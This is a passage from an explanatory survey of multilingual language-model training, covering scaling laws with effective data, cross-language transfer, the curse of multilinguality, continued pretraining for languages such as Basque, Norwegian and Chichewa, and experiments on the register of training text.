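Experiments like these cover only a few mixtures. A scaling law, which is a formula fitted to many training runs, predicts the loss for untested mixtures and model sizes. In *ATLAS*, Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025) fitted one to 774 runs with models from 10 million to 8 billion parameters. About 130 of the runs adapted an existing multilingual model, and the rest started from scratch.

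The basic formula is:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the loss in the target language, the language whose performance the developer wants to predict. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will say next. N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of training text. Each one's term in the formula shrinks as it increases. The researchers fit the constants A, B, α and β to the results for each language.

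The new part is how the formula counts D. Instead of counting all tokens equally, it uses "effective data":

D = (target-language tokens) + τ₁ × (tokens of helper language 1) + τ₂ × (tokens of helper language 2) + … + τ × (all other tokens)

Each weight τ measures how much a token of another language helps the model predict the target language, relative to a token of the target language itself. If English has a weight of 0.1 for French, ten English tokens help the model predict French as much as one French token. A weight of zero means the English text has no effect, and a negative weight means it makes prediction worse. The formula uses separate weights for the three languages that appeared most often alongside the target in the runs, and one shared weight for all other languages.

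Before adding up the tokens, the formula discounts repeated text. If a language has U different tokens and the model trains on no more than that, every token counts in full. Beyond that point, the amount that counts is:

U × [1 + (1 − e^(−λ(D/U − 1))) / λ]

Here D is the number of tokens in that language that the model trains on, including repeats, and λ sets how quickly repeats lose their value. Suppose a language has 1 billion unique tokens and λ is 1. Training on them once counts as 1 billion tokens, twice as 1.63 billion, and ten times as almost exactly 2 billion, the maximum.

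In this example, a model has 2 billion parameters and a language has one billion different tokens. The constants are those that Longpre and colleagues fitted for French with a multilingual tokenizer: E is 0.66, α and β are both 0.45, A is e^7.12 and B is e^8.94. English has a weight of 0.1 and λ is 1, both chosen only for illustration. The first two terms add up to 0.74 in every case, and only the data term changes.

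| Corpus | Target tokens read (billions) | English tokens (billions) | English share | Effective data (billions) | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2 | 10 | 83% | 2.63 | 1.18 |
| English added | 2 | 38 | 95% | 5.43 | 1.06 |
| English displaces target text | 0.6 | 11.4 | 95% | 1.74 | 1.27 |

At the starting point, for instance, the effective data are 1.63 billion from the target language, which the model reads twice, plus a tenth of 10 billion from English. The other two corpora are both 95% English, but one gives a better model than the starting point and the other a worse one.

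The formula also helps explain why Foroutan and colleagues saw little damage below 40% English. With the same French constants and no help from English, cutting a language's data from 3.4 to 2.1 billion tokens raises the predicted loss by about 0.10, and cutting it to 0.34 billion raises the loss by about a further 0.61. A smooth curve with diminishing returns would therefore look flat and then steep, even with no threshold at 40%. Their corpus and tokenizer were different, so this calculation explains only the general shape. In a larger corpus, the steep part would begin at a much higher English share.

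Longpre and colleagues tested the formula on mixtures they had not used to fit it, and it explained 82% of the variation in loss. A version that treated all non-target languages as one group explained 66%, so it matters which other languages a corpus contains.

Dag, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts*, found separate support for discounting repeated text. They fitted a similar formula to smaller models and tested it on a larger one trained on 200 languages. Without the discount, the formula's typical error was 0.32, and the largest errors came from languages whose text was repeated many times in training. With the discount, the typical error was 0.17.

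### Which languages help one another

Longpre and colleagues also measured transfer between pairs of languages. For each pair, they trained a 2-billion-parameter model on 42 billion tokens of the target language alone. They then trained a second model of the same size on half target and half source language, and counted how many tokens it needed in total to reach the same loss on the target. The transfer score is:

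score = (84 billion − tokens needed) / 42 billion

If the bilingual model needs 84 billion tokens, half of them in the target language, it has used the same 42 billion target-language tokens as the monolingual model. The score is then zero, meaning that the source language neither helped nor hurt. If it needs only 63 billion tokens, it has reached the same loss with a quarter less target text, and the score is +0.5. If it needs 105 billion, it has used a quarter more, and the score is −0.5.

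Most languages did not help each other in this sense. Pairs that share a script had an average score of −0.23, which means they needed about 12% more target text for the same result. Pairs with different scripts averaged −0.39, or about 20% more. Languages from the same family also scored higher than unrelated ones, and close relatives such as Spanish and Portuguese scored highest. Script had a larger effect than family, probably because languages with a common alphabet can share tokens.

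Even so, English was among the five best sources for 19 of 30 target languages, more than any other source. French was in the top five for 16 and Spanish for 13. These rankings are compatible with the effect of distance because a source can be in the top five for a language and still have a negative score, if the other sources are worse. For example, Urdu and Pashto had clearly negative scores with every other language in the study, so even their top five sources had negative scores. English also shares its alphabet with many of the targets.

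The quality of the English text probably also affects performance in other languages. DatologyAI trained 3-billion-parameter models on 60 billion tokens, half in English and half in one other language. When it replaced ordinary English web text with a carefully selected and partly rewritten version, test scores in the other language rose in 12 of 13 cases, with an average relative gain of 3.9% (for example, from 40% correct to 41.6%). Spanish, French and German gained 8.6%, while Hindi and Arabic, which are more distant from English, gained 3.9%. Improving the other language's text as well raised the average gain to 16.9%.

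The ranking of sources deserves some caution, because Longpre and colleagues directly measured fewer than a hundred of the 1,444 scores in their full table. They estimated the rest with a statistical model, based on how the loss in each language changed when they trained a multilingual model further on one language at a time. The estimates matched the measured scores fairly well, accounting for 85% of the variation. But the direct measurements cover only ten languages, and Hebrew is not one of them, so its surprising place among the top five sources for 11 targets is based entirely on estimates.

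Transfer can also be one-sided. Across all pairs, how much one language helped another was almost uncorrelated with the benefit in the other direction (−0.11), although closely related languages tended to help each other equally.

In *ShapleyLaw*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained two models on 100 billion tokens each, half of them Chinese. The other half was nearly all Spanish for one model and nearly all Japanese for the other. Neither language is related to Chinese, but the model trained with Japanese had a much lower loss on Chinese text. Japanese writing uses many Chinese characters, so the two languages share a lot of written vocabulary. The result contradicts an earlier scaling law, which assumed that languages help each other only within a family.

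Cao and colleagues then estimated each language's contribution by averaging how much it lowered the loss when added to different combinations of the others. The pattern was nearly the same in models with 50 million and 243 million parameters. English strongly helped several European languages, and Japanese, Korean and Chinese affected each other. Longpre and colleagues, however, found that in larger models, related languages helped each other a little more, and pairs that interfered in small models, such as English and Chinese, had effects closer to zero.

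### The curse of multilinguality

Adding languages to a model can make it worse at the languages it already had. Alexis Conneau and colleagues named this the "curse of multilinguality" in 2020, and the usual explanation is that the languages compete for a limited number of parameters. If so, adding English could make a model worse at another language even when the training text in that language stays the same.

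Foroutan and colleagues tested the curse of multilinguality with 3-billion-parameter models. They fixed English at 40 billion of 100 billion tokens and divided the other 60 billion among 25, 50, 100, 200 or 400 languages. When each language received text in proportion to how much of it existed, English loss was 2.678 with both 25 and 400 languages, and loss on the other large languages was also stable. When the researchers divided the text more evenly, so that small languages got more, English loss rose slightly, from 2.675 to 2.707, and loss on other languages rose by up to 0.1.

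The stable result is weaker evidence against the curse than it seems, because the added languages took up little of the training data. Going from 25 to 400 languages removed only 5 billion of the first 25 languages' 60 billion tokens, compared with 38 billion when the shares were flattened. Most of the damage could therefore come from the earlier languages having less text. When the researchers kept that text constant, the loss rose less, but it still rose with flattened shares. They attribute the remaining increase to limited model capacity and the poor quality of web text in very small languages.

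Longpre and colleagues found a mild "curse of multilinguality", in which adding languages worsens a model's performance. They trained models on up to 50 languages in equal amounts and added the number of languages to their formula for loss. As that number grows, the part of the loss that depends on model size increases, while the part that depends on data shrinks slightly because of transfer between languages. To serve four times as many languages without a higher loss, a developer would need a model 1.4 times as large and 2.74 times as many tokens in total, which is about 32% less text per language. Training would take 3.8 times as much computation, so the computation per language would stay nearly the same.

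Other experiments show that languages can interfere with each other even when the amount of text in each isn't reduced. Gamayun's developers trained two 750-million-parameter models on Wikipedia, one on English alone and one on the same English text plus three other languages. The multilingual model was worse at predicting English.

Dag and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 12 and 200 languages. After training on equal amounts of text in each of the original 12 languages, the models trained on all 200 had a loss on those 12 that was 0.080 higher. Most current large models use a mixture of experts, a design that stores many alternative blocks of parameters but uses only a few of them for each token. With 32 such blocks in each layer, the difference fell to 0.014. This supports the idea that the languages were competing for model capacity, since the extra blocks increased it.

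In Dag and colleagues' largest models, the penalty also appeared only later in training. At first, the 12 languages did better with the other 188 than without them. Added text could therefore seem harmless in a short experiment but not in a longer one. For this reason, Foroutan and colleagues' result is best treated as provisional, though the two experiments are not directly comparable. Foroutan and colleagues added English, which is plentiful and fairly clean, while Dag and colleagues added many small languages with little text.

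Averages can also hide languages that got worse. Dag and colleagues calculated how much more computation a model would need to restore its performance on its original 50 languages after growing to 200. With 1.92 times as much, the average loss on the original 50 returned to its old level, but 32 of them were still worse off. Restoring all 50 took 2.32 times as much. Foroutan and colleagues' main result, that added English does not hurt, is also an average, over 29 languages, so a few of them may have gotten worse.

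### Loss, test scores and scale

Foroutan and colleagues also gave their models ten multiple-choice tests, covering reading comprehension, everyday reasoning and school subjects. Average scores in the other languages did not fall when English displaced some of their text and took up more than half of the 100 billion tokens, although the loss had risen.

One reason may be that the models were too weak for the tests to show a difference, since a score already near chance can't fall much. The 3-billion-parameter model trained on 25 languages scored 30.8% on the English version of MMMLU, a broad four-option exam where guessing gives 25%. On PAWS-X, which asks whether two sentences mean the same, it scored 49.6%, no better than guessing. It did much better at choosing the right ending for a story, scoring 75% where guessing gives 50%. English had 40 billion tokens in that run, far more than any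 other language, so scores in the others were probably closer to chance.

The format of a test can hide what a small model has learned. Gamayun's developers cite an earlier small model that, when it had to answer with a letter, needed 6 trillion training tokens to beat guessing on MMLU, the English original of MMMLU. That is 60 times as many tokens as in Foroutan and colleagues' 100-billion-token corpus. Small models do better when researchers compare the probabilities the models assign to the full text of each answer, so DatologyAI used that method for its 60-billion-token runs.

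Another explanation is that the loss and the tests measure different things. Many of the tests are translated from English. Answering a Thai version of a question about why a glass broke requires some Thai, but the model could have learned the relevant facts about glasses from English. Training on less Thai text might then leave the score unchanged while the model gets worse at Thai idioms, place names and spelling, all of which affect the loss. A flat score on translated tests is therefore weak evidence that a model still works as well for Thai speakers.

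A model's loss can improve without any gain on a task. Dag and colleagues found that extra expert blocks reduced the penalty for adding languages, as measured on held-out text and on MultiBLiMP, a test of grammar. On two tests of everyday reasoning, the extra blocks helped less with 200 languages than with 12.

Later training could also change how strongly a language's share of the corpus affects performance. *Language Exposure Matters* (2026) examines very small models trained on different proportions of English, Dutch and Chinese. A language's share of the corpus accounted for about half of the variation in scores in that language when the models were tested without further training. After further training on the tasks, it accounted for 37% in English and Dutch and 14% in Chinese. Foroutan and colleagues did not test the effect of post-training, which every commercial chatbot goes through.

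The largest question is whether the results hold for models hundreds of times bigger. Longpre et al. and Dag et al. both found that interference between languages shrinks as models grow, which is encouraging for adding text in another language. A larger model would not make up for missing text in the same way, because the data term in the formula does not depend on the number of parameters.

Trinity Large comes closest to a full-scale test. It has 400 billion parameters and trained on 17 trillion tokens of DatologyAI's data, again with about 8% in languages other than English. DatologyAI reports that it does very well in those languages for the amount of computation it used. Trinity Large shows that a mostly English corpus can produce a capable multilingual model, but without a counterpart trained on a different share of English, it doesn't show how much better a more balanced corpus would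 do.

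## Experiments that continue training on one smaller language

Developers who want a good model of Norwegian or Basque usually adapt a larger model already trained on trillions of tokens, most of them English, rather than train one from scratch, because they have too little text in the language. For *Small Languages, Big Models*, Samuel, Mikhailov and colleagues (2024) gathered about 24 billion words of Norwegian, roughly a thousandth of the English text available. By the usual rule for matching a model's size to its training text, that is enough for a model of only about 1 billion parameters.

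These experiments start with a model already trained on English, so researchers can test it before and after the new training to measure what it gains in the new language and which earlier abilities get worse.

### How developers adapt a model

Developers first choose a base model. Zamir, Hamidouche and colleagues (2026) compared three open models on Chichewa, a Bantu language of Malawi, in *BYOL* ("Bring Your Own Language"), a procedure from Microsoft. Each model translated English sentences into Chichewa and back, and the researchers measured how closely the result matched the original in meaning. On a scale of 0 to 100, Google's Gemma 3 scored 54, Llama 3.1 scored 29 and Qwen 3 scored 20, so they chose Gemma 3. This test needs no Chichewa data, but a model that left English words untranslated would also score well.

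Keeping the original model's vocabulary is simplest, but text in the new language then usually takes more tokens. Samuel and colleagues started from Mistral Nemo, a 12-billion-parameter model from the French company Mistral, and replaced its 131,072 tokens with 51,200 new ones fitted to their own corpus. The number of tokens per word fell from 1.79 to 1.22 in Bokmål, the main written standard of Norwegian, and from 2.63 to 1.82 in Northern Sámi, an Indigenous language with 15,000 to 25,000 speakers. As a result, the new model processes Norwegian more than 30% faster.

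A model represents each token by a list of numbers, its embedding, and tokens added by a new vocabulary don't have one. If their embeddings start out wrong, the model makes large errors at first, and training then makes large, essentially random changes to the rest of the model. Samuel and colleagues copied the embeddings of tokens that were in both vocabularies. For each new token, they split it with the old tokenizer and averaged the embeddings of the pieces. They then trained only the embeddings for 1,000 steps before training the whole model. The swap did little damage. Before any further training, accuracy on a Norwegian quiz fell from 47.4% to 44.2%, while scores for translation and for judging the sentiment of reviews rose slightly.

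In *Effective vocabulary expansion of multilingual language models for extremely low-resource languages*, Zheng (2026) worked with languages missing from the base model's training data and used bilingual dictionaries to give each new token starting values close to those of English words with a similar meaning. Zheng tested this on seven languages, including Amharic and Uyghur, with multilingual BERT, an older model that learns by filling in missing words. Compared with random starting values, the method improved name recognition by 2.6% and part-of-speech labelling by 0.5%, and performance in English did not get worse.

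Developers then assemble the training text, and when there is too little, they repeat it or add related languages. Samuel and colleagues trained on 250 billion tokens, which included repeated Norwegian as well as Danish, Swedish, Icelandic, Faroese, English and computer code. They had only 40 million words of Northern Sámi and trained on the smallest collections up to 16 times. Most developers also mix in English to limit forgetting. English made up 20% of the tokens in the Basque experiments described below and a third in the Chichewa ones.

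The learning rate and the number of trained parameters also control how far the model can move from its starting point. The learning rate sets the size of each adjustment to the parameters. To save memory, developers can use low-rank updates (LoRA), which freeze the original parameters and train a much smaller set of numbers that modify them. Zamir and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 on Chichewa text. Its average Chichewa score rose from 40.0 to 43.6 with a small set of extra numbers, to 49.6 with a set eight times as large, and to 51.8 when they trained all the parameters.

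The result is still a base model, so developers finish with instruction training, or they merge the new model with an existing chat model.

### Basque with and without English

The clearest experiment on forgetting is in Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2025), *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation*. They continued training the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, whose original corpus was less than 0.005% Basque, on a Basque corpus of 4.7 billion tokens. One version trained on Basque alone, and another on a mix in which 20% of the tokens were English. Both trained for 10,000 steps, so the mixed version trained on about a fifth less Basque.

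The first of their three measurements was perplexity on held-out text from the same Basque corpus. The perplexities in the table below are comparable because all the versions share a tokenizer.

The second was the average score on four multiple-choice tests in Basque, which cover trivia, language proficiency, exam questions and reading. Guessing would give 25.6%. Most prompts begin with five solved questions, so a model needs to know Basque and to work out from the examples what kind of answer to give (in-context learning).

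The third, a test named Copain, measures in-context learning without any language. A prompt might contain the lines "85, 24, 63: 85" and "29, 47, 79: 79", followed by a new list, and the model must infer that it should return the largest number. Other versions ask for the smallest number, the only even number or the letter that comes first in the alphabet. Picking an item at random from each list would score about 31%.

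| Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) | Basque perplexity | Basque tests (%) | Pattern test, Copain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 23.64 | 27.43 | 44.67 |
| Basque only | 3.58 | 28.89 | 20.12 |
| Basque only, half the learning rate | 8.76 | 27.98 | 26.43 |
| Basque only, a tenth of the learning rate | 8.29 | 27.42 | 29.43 |
| Basque only, low-rank updates | 3.68 | 28.03 | 39.61 |
| Basque with 20% English | 3.35 | 34.14 | 43.43 |
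| Basque with English in the first tenth of training | 3.08 | 35.12 | 42.94 |
| Basque only, with weight averaging | 2.98 | 34.89 | 42.66 |

Training on Basque alone made the model much better at predicting Basque text, as measured by perplexity, but hardly better at answering questions in Basque. Perplexity alone would therefore have made the training look successful. The model's score on the pattern test fell below chance, so it had probably stopped following the examples it was given.

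The pattern score fell to nearly zero in the first few steps, then recovered slowly but did not return to its old level. The parameters moved further from their starting values in the first 10 steps than the mixed version's parameters did in all 10,000.

At a tenth of the original learning rate, the model kept a little more of its in-context learning but learned Basque much less well, and its score on the Basque tests was the same as before training. Low-rank updates preserved most of the pattern score but also barely improved the score on the Basque tests.

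Adding English text preserved nearly all of the in-context learning and raised the Basque score to 34.1%. Most of the gain came from trivia, where accuracy rose from 29.5% to 44.5%. The model was still weak in Basque. It stayed near chance on reading comprehension and solved 9.6% of Basque arithmetic problems, compared with 2.4% before training and 1.9% after training on Basque alone.

Elhady and colleagues think that English helps by softening the sudden change of language at the start. Their best evidence is that including English only in the first 1,000 steps worked about as well as including it throughout. They also tried weight averaging, which needs no English. After every step, they set each parameter to 92% of its previous value plus 8% of its new one, so the model changes more slowly. This gave similar scores on the main tests and 5.6% on arithmetic.

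The weight-averaging result is harder to accept than the others. If the averaging works exactly as the paper's formula describes, it shrinks every adjustment to 8% of its size. That is almost the same as using a tenth of the learning rate, and the run that did so failed. The implementation may differ from the formula. The result for English at the start does not depend on this.

How much English helps also varies with the base model and the language. With the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, it raised the Basque score from 35.2% to 42.5%. The difference was 3.4 points with Gemma 2 and only 0.9 points with Llama 3.1 (54.8% against 55.8%). Those two newer models could already predict Basque fairly well, so the change of language was less abrupt. Forgetting may therefore be less of a problem for developers who start from a recent model.

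In Arabic and Indonesian, adding English to the training data improved scores on local tests by 1.7 and 3.9 points, but it didn't protect in-context learning as it had in Basque. The pattern score fell from 44.7% to 32.6% in Arabic and 30.8% in Indonesian, about the level of random guessing. English was therefore only a partial remedy, and its best results were in Basque. Elhady and colleagues tested no other helper language, and they did not measure whether the model kept its performance in English.

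### Gains and losses in Norwegian

The Norwegian project used most of the precautions described above, including a new vocabulary with realigned embeddings, and mixed English and code into the training text. The adapted model, NorMistral-11B, improved a great deal on some tests and got worse on others.

| Test | Mistral Nemo, before | NorMistral-11B, after |
|---|---|---|
| Quizzes from the Norwegian broadcaster, Bokmål (%) | 47.4 | 63.7 |
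| The same, Nynorsk (%) | 47.2 | 71.9 |
| Common sense, Bokmål (%) | 46.9 | 61.0 |
| Elementary science, Bokmål (%) | 86.9 | 77.9 |
| Reading comprehension (Belebele), Bokmål (%) | 62.8 | 56.7 |
| Translation from English into Northern Sámi (BLEU) | 6.5 | 50.4 |

Nynorsk is one of the two written standards of Norwegian, and about 10 to 15% of the population uses it. BLEU scores a translation from 0 to 100 by counting the words and phrases it shares with a human translation.

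The origin of the tests explains only part of the pattern. Mikhailov, Mæhlum and colleagues (2025), in *A Collection of Question Answering Datasets for Norwegian*, built the quiz test from more than 500 quizzes that the national broadcaster NRK published between 2017 and 2024. One question is what "læsta" means in a North Norwegian phrase, and the choices are friends, reading material, peace and quiet, or woollen socks. The science test adapts a popular English one, and a model can answer questions such as whether marshmallows are softer than steel from what it learned in English. But the common-sense test also comes from an English original, and the adapted model did better on it.

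Samuel and colleagues suggest that Mistral Nemo may have seen the well-known tests, or their answers, during its original training. Its high scores would then be partly due to memorised answers, and the later drop would be due to losing them. Ordinary forgetting is just as plausible, since the score on another reading test fell from 76.5 to 66.2 halfway through the continued training and returned to 76.7 only at the end. The published scores aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

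*NorEval* (2025), a set of 24 Norwegian tests, compares four adapted models with the models they started from. All four adapted models scored higher on knowledge of Norwegian, such as idioms, punctuation and grammar, and on translation between Norwegian and English. Mistral-7B, for example, rose from 23.4 to 59.2 on knowledge of Norwegian after Samuel and colleagues adapted it, on a scale where random guessing scores 0. All four also scored lower on a test of truthfulness, which checks whether a model repeats common misconceptions, with the adapted Mistral-7B falling from 46.0 to 31.6. This test also comes from an English original, so the same two explanations apply.

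Instruction training can undo some of the gain. It lowered the same adapted model's score on the Norwegian language tests from 59 to about 16. The researchers read 100 answers from instruction-trained models to Norwegian language and translation tasks and found that 23% had switched to another language, often English, Swedish or Danish. Clearer prompts might prevent some of this, but an adapted base model's scores are a poor guide to the performance of the chatbot that a developer eventually releases.

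Samuel and colleagues did not test NorMistral in English, so the price of the Norwegian gains in English is unknown.

### Galician and European Portuguese

Adapting a model to a variety with a large relative also raises the question of what text to use. Llama 3.1 was trained on a good deal of Portuguese, but most Portuguese collections are mainly Brazilian. In *Enhancing Large Language Models for Underrepresented Varieties*, Rodríguez, Gamallo and colleagues (2025) continued training the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 on European Portuguese and Galician. Galician is spoken in north-western Spain and developed from the same medieval language as Portuguese.

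Rodríguez and colleagues tested whether to train one model on both varieties or a separate model for each, whether to use a large, noisy corpus or a smaller, carefully chosen one, and whether to add instructions and answers to the pretraining text or leave them for later. Training on the two varieties together improved both the quality of the writing and the models' ability to carry out tasks, especially with the carefully chosen text. This agrees with the finding from training from scratch that closely related languages help each other most. The evaluation was designed for the two target varieties and not for English, so the result applies to those varieties.

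The large corpus came from the web and included social media and forums, while the smaller, carefully chosen one consisted of literary works, academic publications, news articles and official documents. A developer who picks the smaller corpus for its quality therefore also picks formal language and discards most conversational text. Better scores with the smaller corpus could come from its cleaner text or from tests and measures that favour formal writing.

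### Translated text and merging for Chichewa and Māori

Zamir and colleagues had far less text than the Norwegian or Basque teams, so they machine-translated English educational web pages into Chichewa and into Māori, the Indigenous language of New Zealand. They also used a large language model to rewrite all the text, making it clearer and better structured and removing toxic passages. The final Chichewa mixture had 433 million tokens, in equal parts real Chichewa, translated Chichewa and English, and they trained the model on it for four passes.

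They tested the ingredients one at a time on the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3.

| Training text | Average score in Chichewa | Average score in English |
|---|---|---|
| None (original Gemma 3) | 39.95 | 65.17 |
| Raw Chichewa web text | 48.77 | 64.58 |
| The same text, rewritten | 49.44 | 65.24 |
| Rewritten Chichewa and English | 49.60 | 65.37 |
| The above plus translated Chichewa | 51.82 | 65.29 |

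Raw web text accounted for nearly nine of the twelve points gained in Chichewa, and translated text for about two. English performance hardly changed in any version, even when the mixture contained no English. This differs from the collapse of in-context learning in Basque. Zamir and colleagues started from a newer model, used a fifth of the Basque learning rate and trained on much less text, and any of these could explain the difference.

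The average score in Māori rose from 36.1 to 47.7 for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 44.9 to 51.8 for the 12-billion-parameter model. Larger models gained less in both languages because they started from a higher level. However, the larger model's score on Māori arithmetic fell from 58.4% to 52.0%.

These averages may overstate how much the models improved at Chichewa. Most of the tests are machine translations from English, and so is a third of the training text, so a model could gain points by getting used to the style of machine-translated Chichewa. The scores partly fit this explanation. The 4-billion-parameter model gained 18 points on a machine-translated science test, compared with 4.5 on a broad knowledge exam and 7 on a reading test, both translated by people. But it also improved greatly at translating English into Chichewa, measured against human translations, so much of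 the gain is real. None of the tests covers life in Malawi, though, and text translated from American web pages would not help much with that.

After instruction training, the Chichewa model had lost ground in many other languages, and it was worse than Google's chat version of Gemma 3 at avoiding bias and toxic text in English. Part of the reason is that the researchers began from the base model, which had not gone through Google's safety training. They repaired this by merging the two models. Both started from the same base, so the change that each training made is simply the difference between two sets of parameters, and those differences can be added together:

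merged model = base + 0.4 × (chat version − base) + 0.6 × (Chichewa version − base)

The first difference reflects Google's instruction and safety training, and the second reflects the Chichewa training. Giving the second more weight raised Chichewa scores but eventually lowered English scores. A weight of 0.6 gave the best average of the two. At that weight, the merged model scored 50.9 on the Chichewa tests, compared with 36.9 for Google's chat version.

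Merging also restored most of the scores in other languages. On ToxiGen, an English test of toxicity where higher is better, the chat version scored 81.5, the unmerged Chichewa model 42.5 and the merged one 77.6. On another test of toxic output, where lower is better, the merged model scored 1.44, compared with 0.35 for the chat version, so some of the safety training was lost. Zamir and colleagues write that merging is unlikely to guarantee safe behaviour in the new language, which these English tests don't measure.

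### Japanese and the dispute over cost

Earlier studies, including Fujii and colleagues' work on Japanese, reported that continued pretraining produces a strong model at far lower cost than training from scratch. Takase and Honda dispute that it offers any cost advantage. They compared adapted Japanese models with the original models and with models trained on a lot of Japanese from the start.

Most of the adapted models scored higher on knowledge of Japan after the extra training. Llama-3.1-Swallow, trained on a further 210 billion Japanese tokens, rose from 30.7 to 58.3 on NIILC, a Japanese question-answering test, and from 53.2% to 60.0% on Japanese school arithmetic. Its English scores fell by two points or less. Bakeneko, a version of Qwen 2.5 adapted with only 18 billion Japanese tokens, had nearly the same scores on cultural tests as before.

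Another adapted Qwen model, from the Japanese company ABEJA, improved on all three cultural tests, but its score on Japanese arithmetic fell from 76.0% to 32.8%. The drop was not catastrophic forgetting, because the model still knew arithmetic and could read the questions: it solved 83.2% of them when the worked examples in the prompt showed it how to reason in English. Something went wrong when it wrote out its reasoning in Japanese, which is a serious fault in a model for Japanese users.

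To compare training compute, Takase and Honda multiply a model's number of parameters by the number of tokens it trained on. They do this once for all the tokens and once for only the Japanese tokens, including those in the original pretraining. Few developers publish the number of Japanese tokens, so Takase and Honda estimate it by sampling the model's output, as they did for English. The table uses the second measure for their main models and averages the scores on the three tests of Japanese culture.

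| Model | Japanese tokens (billions) | Parameters × Japanese tokens (10²¹) | Average cultural score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 274 | 2.2 | 43.3 |
| Swallow, adapted from Llama 3.1 8B | 484 | 3.9 | 69.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 144 | 4.6 | 53.7 |
| ELYZA, adapted from Qwen 2.5 32B | 164 | 5.2 | 61.7 |
| ABEJA, adapted from Qwen 2.5 32B | 214 | 6.8 | 68.0 |
| Sarashina 2.2 3B, trained from scratch | 2,339 | 7.0 | 67.4 |
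| LLM-jp 3.1 13B, trained from scratch | 911 | 11.8 | 67.1 |

Across these and some additional sizes of the same models, Takase and Honda find that cultural scores rise with the logarithm of the computation spent on Japanese, so each doubling adds about the same number of points. An adapted model gains quickly when the original had seen little Japanese, because doubling a small amount takes little computation, and the gain shrinks as the amount grows. The adapted models and those trained from scratch lie roughly along the same line, so Takase and Honda conclude that the same amount of Japanese training adds the same cultural knowledge in either case. Scores on translated tests follow total computation instead.

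The fit is loose. R², the proportion of the variation in scores that a line accounts for, is 0.57 for Japanese computation and cultural knowledge and 0.60 for total computation and translated tests, which leaves about two-fifths of the variation unexplained. The models come from different companies, with different data and instruction training, and the token counts are estimates. Swallow has the highest cultural score in the table with the second-lowest amount of Japanese computation, which would be odd if that computation alone determined the score. All the evidence comes from Japanese, which has an unusually large amount of text. Takase and Honda expect the result to hold for other languages because the procedure is the same, but no one has tested this.

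Much of the dispute depends on whether to count the training Meta had already done. Takase and Honda count the Japanese text already used to train Llama 3.1 toward Swallow's total. A developer who starts from Llama has to train only on the new text, 1.7 of the 3.9 units in the table, plus any other text in the mixture. By the same estimates, Sarashina's entire training, including its English, took about 33 units. Adaptation therefore required much less training by the developer, even if each Japanese token improved the model no more than it would have improved a model trained from scratch.

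In the Norwegian project, Samuel and colleagues made a better-controlled comparison by training two 7-billion-parameter models with the same architecture, tokenizer and Norwegian corpus, one from scratch and the other starting from Mistral-7B.

| Test | From scratch | Adapted from Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension (F1) | 43.7 | 64.8 |
| Sentiment of reviews (F1) | 80.3 | 84.9 |
| Norwegian quizzes (%) | 48.2 | 57.9 |
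| Translation into Bokmål (BLEU) | 53.4 | 57.2 |

The adapted model was better on all four, including the quizzes about Norwegian language and culture. So for the same Norwegian text, starting from an English-centred model did save effort. Some of the advantage may come from Norwegian text in Mistral-7B's original training data, and some of the quiz questions test general knowledge that is available in English. The Norwegian corpus is also much smaller than the Japanese ones, and knowledge from other languages probably helps more when a language has less text of its own.

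Longpre and colleagues tested how long the advantage of starting from a multilingual model lasts. They trained 2-billion-parameter models in eight languages, some from scratch and some from a multilingual model they had already trained. The adapted models predicted the language better at first, but the models trained from scratch overtook them after 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. Longpre and colleagues do not explain why the languages differ, and they note that the crossover would shift with a different starting model.

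Larger models also need more tokens to reach the crossover. The computation required rises with the number of parameters to the power 1.65. Since computation is proportional to parameters times tokens, the number of tokens rises with parameters to the power 0.65, so a model four times as large would need about 2.5 times as many tokens. If the trend holds for an 8-billion-parameter model, the crossover would lie between roughly 350 and 700 billion tokens, more than Swallow's 210 billion.

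This estimate measures loss in the target language, not cultural knowledge, so it doesn't directly contradict Takase and Honda. Its starting model had also seen all the target languages, whereas Llama 2 had seen very little Basque. Even so, smaller languages almost certainly fall short of the crossover. The Basque corpus has 4.7 billion tokens, and the Norwegian one has about 30 billion, at 1.22 tokens per word. Neither comes near the crossover without many repetitions, and each repetition helps less than the last.

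Some languages have too little text even for adaptation. Zamir and colleagues put the minimum at about 5 million words and recommend translation for languages with less. For Inuktitut, an Inuit language of northern Canada, they trained a separate system to translate questions into English before a chatbot answered them. With this system, GPT-4o's accuracy on a multiple-choice exam was 14.6 points higher than when it answered directly in Inuktitut, but still lower than on the English original.

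## Experiments that vary the register of the training text

Researchers have also trained models from scratch on equal amounts of text in different registers. The results depend heavily on the choice of test. A model trained on conversation may be worse than one trained on an encyclopedia at answering questions about school science, but better at answering questions about how people talk.

### One model for each register

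In *Register Always Matters* (2025), the largest of these experiments, Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues trained a separate 1.71-billion-parameter English model on each of 12 kinds of web text.

The team used a classifier that three of its four members had earlier helped train on web pages with register labels. It scores each document on nine main registers and 25 narrower ones. The team accepted every label that scored at least 0.4, so a page can have one label, several or none. For example, a page that explains how bicycle gears work and then how to adjust them could count as both description and instruction. The team treated pages with both of those labels as a separate category.

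Each model trained on about 100 billion tokens. Some registers had less text than that, so the speech model trained on its 32 billion tokens about three times and the lyrics model on its 20 billion about five times. The researchers then averaged each model's scores on nine multiple-choice tests in English.

| Training text | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| Pages that both describe and instruct | 46.5 |
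| All registers, in their natural proportions | 45.7 |
| Descriptions of a thing or person | 45.2 |
| Opinion (reviews, opinion blogs, sermons) | 44.7 |
| Instructions and recipes | 44.7 |
| Narrative (news and blogs) | 44.1 |
| Informational pages, such as wikis | 43.7 |
| Discussion forums | 43.1 |
| Interviews and speeches | 42.2 |
| News alone | 41.8 |
| Advertising and commercial pages | 39.3 |
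| Machine-translated text | 37.4 |
| Song lyrics and poems | 35.8 |

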